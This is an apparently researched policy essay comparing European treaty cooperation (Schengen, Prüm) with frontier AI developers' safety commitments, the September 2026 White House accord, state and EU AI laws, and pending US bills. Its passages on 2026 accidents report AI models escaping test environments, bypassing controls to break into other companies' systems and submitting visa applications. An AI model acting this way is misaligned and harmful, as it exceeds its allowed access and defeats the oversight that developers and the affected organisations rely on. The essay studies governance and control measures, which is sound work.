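The outsiders were partly to blame, though. The seven had invited Britain to join the negotiations, but it declined because it disliked parts of the draft. When the Lords asked why it had not joined and tried to change those parts, the minister had no satisfactory answer.

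The usual reply to the critics is that the alternative was no rules, and for Schengen this is convincing. The Community had aimed to abolish border checks since the early 1970s but had made almost no progress, and Gehring thinks it would have moved much more slowly without the five countries. Comte and Lavenex (2025) judge that letting some countries go ahead worked for roughly two decades, until rising migration strained the arrangement. It opened borders, brought the cooperation into the EU and drew in non-EU countries.

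The reply is weaker for Prüm, because other routes were available by 2005. The closer cooperation procedure introduced at Amsterdam was open to groups of eight or more, and the seven signatories could easily have found an eighth. Five months after the signing, the Commission published a broader proposal for sharing police data, but negotiations on that proposal stopped once Germany began promoting Prüm. The committee saw no reason why the Commission's proposal could not have produced the same matches between German and Austrian records. But that proposal also needed unanimity, and several governments had objected, some on constitutional grounds, when Schily proposed exchanging DNA and fingerprint data to the Council in 2004.

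## What have frontier developers promised, and have they kept it?

AI developers made their first major joint safety promises on 21 July 2023 at President Joe Biden's White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have testers inside and outside the company check a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Their other commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and encourage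 outsiders to report flaws.

All these commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on largely the same subjects took effect, a provision that resembles the replacement clause in Article 142 of the Schengen Convention.

A second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The sixteen original signatories were more international and included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

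Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework (a policy on how it tests for severe risks) before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable without safeguards. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two developers could both keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

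### What researchers could check

Neither set of commitments gave anyone the job of checking compliance. Outside researchers took it on, using whatever the companies had published.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

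These scores measure disclosure, so a developer that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how would score zero. There are decent security reasons for publishing little. The zeros strongly suggest that nobody outside could tell whether the eleven companies had neglected security, but they are only weak evidence that the companies had.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, all of them among the twenty signatories. The eight signatories missing from the list included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. Some of the twelve had also done less than they promised. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and it covered future models but not those already on offer. xAI then missed its own deadline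 of May 2025 for the final version, which it published in August.

It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published safety information about it only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, and no court or regulator had the authority to settle the dispute.

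Some promises also became conditional on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The clause is understandable given how hard developers compete, but if every developer has one, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

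### Calls to slow down in 2026

A US executive order of June 2026 also let developers choose whether to take part in government review of AI models. In July, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* addressed a more ambitious idea, pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance.

A series of accidents made the idea more urgent. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had also reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat AI poses to humanity.

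On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His most concrete proposal was that frontier developers should give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could watch how a developer handles safety day to day. Evaluators inside the company could learn whether staff had skipped a test or a manager had overruled them, which they could not learn just by testing the finished model.

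Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would do the same. Within days, the two competitors had announced the same policy without signing anything.

The essay's proposals on pace would need much more cooperation. Amodei hoped that the leading developers, with the help of the US and other democratic governments, could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. For agreements with authoritarian governments, he described a ladder of increasing difficulty:

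- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of every model before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. In his view, slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. That is plausible if every leading developer slows down by a similar amount, but a country that suspects the other side of cheating would expect to lose more.

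Altman, Musk and other industry leaders publicly agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman also said he would welcome a federal framework, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. According to ABC News, competition at home and with China, the profit motive, and President Trump's objections stood in the way of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI put this off while it worked on safety.

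OpenAI did slow down at least once. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and that Altman said on television the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI made this decision itself and could reverse it without asking anybody, and no competitor had promised to wait in the meantime.

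Reports in 2026 also described safety cooperation between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This may do a lot of good, but unless the companies have agreed on terms, any of them can stop without breaking a promise.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI halted its rollout, the White House accord was ready for signature. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. President Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

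webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four main clauses, which the accord calls layers. They resemble a bank's risk controls, where one group runs the controls, another checks them, an outside auditor reviews them, and a board committee oversees all of this work.

Under the first clause, each company must have robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The clause mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This duty is stricter than the rest of the accord because it requires a result rather than a procedure. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would have had trouble meeting it in the months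 before they signed.

The leading developers already had controls like these. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the controls do not always work. An OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after bypassing a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. For these companies, the first clause is mostly a promise to improve controls they already had.

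The second clause requires an internal team to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. Such a team can see more than any outsider, but it works for the company whose product it may have to delay. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal warnings months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's staff had found the problem, but the company lacked somebody with the power to insist on a solution.

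Under the third clause, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer would pass with modest controls that work perfectly, but might not if it adopted more ambitious ones that sometimes fail. The clause also lets the company choose the auditor and does not require anyone to publish the findings. Amodei's embedded evaluators would check more thoroughly, since an auditor who comes in once a year cannot watch daily decisions.

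It is also unclear what standard the auditors would apply. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI safety has no rules as established. Deutscher mentions one attempt, an AI safety audit framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies, but the accord does not refer to it or any other framework.

Under the fourth clause, an independent committee of each company's board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee therefore has the power that the internal team may lack. Its independence depends on who controls the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can decide who becomes a director.

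The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They wrote in the accord, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and added that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them. Unlike the Prüm Convention and the Fiscal Compact, the accord sets no date for codifying the steps, and its signatories did not agree that legislation should follow.

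Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei, saying the accord would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that it is very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. If he is right, the third clause will be difficult to carry out, because it depends on outsiders examining the models. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and noted that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

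Its supporters can reasonably reply that the accord made public a list of things to check. Since September, a journalist who asks whether Nvidia or SpaceX has a board committee on AI safety is asking whether the company has kept its word to the president, not just whether it follows good practice. That may have some effect on companies that need export licences, government contracts and planning permission for data centres, but only if the president wants to use his influence.

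### From signature to the first deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI.) The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

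The task force assigned Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to run a working group on the accord. It also assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems, and the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

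None of the accord's four clauses requires a company to report incidents to the government, so the task force was already demanding more than the companies had agreed to. Schengen's Executive Committee also filled gaps in an agreement, but the states had to carry out its decisions. The task force's leaders, by contrast, did not say what they would do to a company that reported late.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies again, and they agreed on the first deadlines. Stan, citing the White House statement, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity as due in December. By 31 January 2027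 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The deadlines concern preparations. A company can meet the one for auditors by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for completing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is also none for fully implementing the safeguards. The White House has not defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor models' behavior, and it says the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures.

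In December 1994, after years of preparation, the Schengen ministers set a date for the result itself, the end of border checks. The White House accord was only two months old when it got its deadlines, so it would be unfair to expect as much of it. Still, a company could meet all the December and January deadlines without any outsider examining a single model.

As of early December no deadline has passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep this promise. The best guide is the Seoul commitments, which also required something visible by a fixed date. Well over half of the signatories produced it, some of them late. The six companies now have an advantage because most of them already do part of what they promised. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia were also on METR's list of twelve companies.

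### Which of these promises are pacts?

Who can act on a broken promise depends partly on whom the company made it to. A government can threaten legislation or buy from another company. If a company misleads the public, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to act against it for deception. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Competitors have a remedy only if they have made something like a contract with each other.

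| Promise | Mainly made to | What the companies owe one another |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | To share information about risks |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | To work towards sharing information |
| Information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | One another | To share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities |
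| Individual safety frameworks | The public | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | The public | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US government and the public | To meet regularly and develop standards |

If a pact is any voluntary commitment that competing developers make jointly, whether to one another or to a government, then the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments, the Forum's agreement and the White House accord all qualify. The safety frameworks do not, because each company writes its own and can change it alone. Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers to admit embedded evaluators do not qualify either, because Anthropic did not make its offer conditional on OpenAI's. If OpenAI never lets an evaluator in, it will disappoint the public but will not have broken an agreement with Anthropic.

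Schengen was a pact in a stronger sense, because each state relied on the others' border checks and took part in inspecting them. Little in the White House accord works this way. Apart from the regular meetings, it consists of six parallel promises in one document. If Meta fails to hire an auditor, Google's duties stay the same, and Google has no right to inspect Meta or complain about the failure.

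The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, comes closer. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. Under this agreement members depend on one another, because each gives away information that might embarrass it and expects warnings in return. The pact is modest, and outsiders cannot easily find out how much the members tell each other. But the Forum may become more important, since Faisal reports that communication between the task force and the six companies will now run through it.

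An agreement on pacing would be a pact in the full Schengen sense, because each developer would have to rely on its competitors to slow down too and would want a way to check that they had. The White House accord contains no limit on pace, and on the morning of the signing Trump said that he would "never stifle" the technology. Developers that want a common limit would therefore have to agree on it without the support of the government that brought them together in September, and antitrust law might prevent them from doing so.

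## How are developers' promises being turned into law?

Pacing is still only a promise, but some of the developers' older commitments have become legal duties. A promise can gain legal force in four ways. A legislature can require companies to do what they promised. A regulator can accept an official code of practice as evidence that a company is obeying a broader law. A law can refer to a technical standard, giving the standard legal effect. And a court can find that a developer was careless because it did not do what most of its competitors do.

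### From the Seoul text to California's SB 53

The safety framework is the clearest example of a promise that a legislature made compulsory. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to show how they were meeting their commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Sixteen months later California enacted SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework for managing catastrophic risks (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

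The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information. It therefore made the practice compulsory, which is the last step in the sequence that Wildeford describes.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "Severe" risks, which the text does not define | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds |
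| Risk thresholds | Set them and explain how | Describe how the company sets and assesses them |
| A model whose risks stay above the threshold | Do not develop or deploy it | No rule |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons | Publish them with a justification within 30 days |
| Outside evaluators | Explain how they are involved, if at all | Describe their use, and summarise their role for each new model |
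| Breaking the framework | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue it. But the legislature left out the strongest promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model that the company cannot make safe enough. A developer that includes this promise in its framework must honor it until it removes it, which it can do by publishing the new version with a justification. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its requirements when a competitor releases a risky model seems compatible with SB 53 for the same reason. Because the law enforces whatever companies put in their frameworks, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

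SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year need a framework. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These are outside estimates, and the law also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so it may cover more developers. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold could miss some very capable models. California's technology department must recommend whether to change the threshold every year, starting by January 2027.

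Several duties in SB 53 go further than the Seoul text. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. They may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

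The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a stolen model or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone would usually not count. California would therefore probably not have heard about most of the accidents of 2026 through this channel.

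### New York and Illinois follow California

Early versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act were stronger, with outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a ban on deploying high-risk models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's framework duty almost word for word, including the finding about industry best practice.

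New York did add a regulator. The large developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The department can also make rules, so it can add detail without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It is the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

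| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
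| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is stricter than the one in the White House accord, which has none of the following rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

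The two share a weakness, though. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means having a framework that covers the required subjects and following it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass. Latham & Watkins also expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

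Illinois enacted its audit requirement twelve weeks before six companies jointly promised audits at the White House. But the companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so the strictest of the three laws will probably shape what it does across the country. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state model is emerging. The states have acted before Congress, somewhat as the five original Schengen countries acted before the European Community.

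In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and New York's law both expressly rule out private lawsuits under their provisions. *SB0315* also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU passed a law first and worked out the details with industry afterwards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The act describes these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet them.

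Signing the Code is voluntary, but the act's underlying duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Under Article 53(4), signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign must show this by other adequate means, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* expects them to face more complex work and possibly closer scrutiny.

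Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Anthropic, and the Commission's AI Office had set up a taskforce to help them apply it consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026)).

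The safety chapter requires more of developers than SB 53 does. Signatories must have outside evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The EU's computing threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The lower threshold covers about fifteen more models, according to the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS uses. The AI Office can also designate smaller models for these duties.

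Article 56 of the AI Act gives the Commission two ways to strengthen this system. It can formally approve the Code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not define that phrase, and a company could still show compliance in another way after approval. Alternatively, the Commission can set common rules for everyone, but only if there is no finished code or the AI Office considers the code inadequate. The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so Meta is unlikely to face common rules unless that assessment changes.

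Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a provider to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas a first violation in any of the three US states would cost it at most $1 million.

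The EU kept to this date even though it postponed other parts of the act. Its rules on high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. After four months, it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use its new powers. It has been reluctant to sue governments over border checks, but it needs their votes in the Council and does not depend on companies such as OpenAI in the same way. It may worry more about a trade dispute with Washington.

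The Code could also have legal effects outside Europe. An Illinois bill other than SB 315 would let some developers meet a requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56.

### Standards that laws refer to

How much force a technical standard gains from a law depends on what the law tells companies to do with it.

SB 53 gives standards very little force. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. New York and Illinois copied this clause. A developer that considered a standard and rejected most of it could probably say so and still comply.

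The EU's AI Act gives a company more legal benefit for following a standard than for following the Code. Once an official European standard covers the duties of model providers, the Commission must presume that a company following it complies with those duties. The standard will then replace the Code as the main way to show compliance. A company may still use other means, but must prove that they are adequate.

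California's rules on reporting incidents contain a stronger mechanism. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standards. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law, even if the document is guidance that is not binding under federal law.

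New York has a similar option for incident reports. Illinois extends the option to its whole act, but only if the federal document also requires independent audits. The current White House accord would not qualify in any of these states because it has no rule on reporting incidents. These clauses resemble the arrangement that did well in the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, in which developers could choose whether to make commitments but were then liable for keeping them.

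Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has such standards, but hardly any exist yet for AI safety audits, so whoever writes the first credible ones may decide in practice what the Illinois audit involves.

### Industry practice as evidence in court

In negligence cases, courts can treat a common practice as a measure of reasonable care without any new statute. According to Wildeford, a safety practice is likely to count when it addresses a recognised risk, experts agree that it is a good approach, and it is common in the industry, though not necessarily universal.

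Suppose most large developers test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks, but one skips the test and its model disables a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could use the other developers' published frameworks as evidence of what a careful company does. Unlike a voluntary commitment, negligence law can therefore apply to a developer that never promised to test.

Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. The appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. AI developers could likewise lose a case for omitting a precaution that none of them had taken.

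Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who describe three situations in which developers might be liable: careless development, such as when a model creates a damaging computer worm; AI systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways; and failure to guard against malicious use. In all three, the victim usually has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the damage, which is difficult when outsiders know little about how a model works. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any developer could pay.

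The state laws leave this route open. SB 53, for example, adds to a developer's existing duties rather than replacing them. A developer's published framework could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit against that developer or a competitor, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep it vague.

### Britain's delayed bill

Britain was early to promise a law on frontier AI but kept collecting pledges from developers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

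Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

The year passed without a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the legislation to stay in step with the Trump administration. In September 2026 Britain was still gathering voluntary pledges, in the form of the ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation. Labour's majority was large enough that no opposing party could have blocked a bill in the House of Commons. The government seems to have cared more about relations with Washington, and perhaps about attracting AI investment, than about keeping to its timetable.

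### Congress at the end of 2026

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The government has also used powers that Congress created for other purposes. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

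President Trump has tried to restrain the states. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years while writing many of their elements into federal law.

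In September, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would require companies to design AI with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge those blocks in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

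Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September calling for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Little of this reached a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, an attempt to pass an AI bill in the Senate failed.

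By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
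| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards | Government approval before release |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once | Yes, by refusing approval |
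| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three would leave stronger state laws in place, a sharp change from the June and September drafts. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, but its evaluators would work for the government and would test models before a company used them, even internally. It is also the first bill to deal directly with pacing. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or of the resources used to develop them, within set limits. It could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

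The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor so far. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

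### Do only modest laws pass?

The state record fits fairly well with CSIS's finding that modest laws mirroring industry practice passed while stronger ones failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on the owners of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes the shutdown rule. In July 2025 California's lawmakers added to SB 53 a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also lost its strongest clauses before it became final.

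The evidence is limited because CSIS compared only six state bills, of which three had passed, two were pending, and only SB 1047 had clearly failed. The rest of the evidence consists of clauses that lawmakers deleted along the way. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same limitation. That makes it more likely that SB 1047 failed because its duties were heavy and the industry opposed them.

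Illinois is the main exception, because its audit requirement survived although the same idea had failed in California and New York. The EU is another, since its AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. But European lawmakers left the details to a code, and the companies that would have to follow it argued hard over its rule on outside evaluation.

It is also hard to tell how much the laws reflected what companies already did and how much companies changed their practice because they expected laws. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same few companies, experts and campaign groups took part in one process after another. Rishi Bommasani, for instance, helped lead work on the EU Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

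CSIS's analysis ends in June 2026, before most of the summer's accidents became public. The December bills go well beyond industry practice, so passing one would break the pattern. Until then, the state laws mostly make it harder for developers to abandon what the leading companies already do. They do not let officials stop a dangerous release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. None of the three state laws would have let anyone stop another developer from releasing such a model.

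## May competing developers lawfully make a safety pact?

Belgium, France and the other three signatories of the Schengen Agreement needed no one's permission to open their borders to each other. The Treaty of Rome left member states free to make treaties among themselves as long as these respected Community law, a condition that Article 134 of the Schengen Convention repeated. But it prohibited agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the United States had banned such agreements since 1890.

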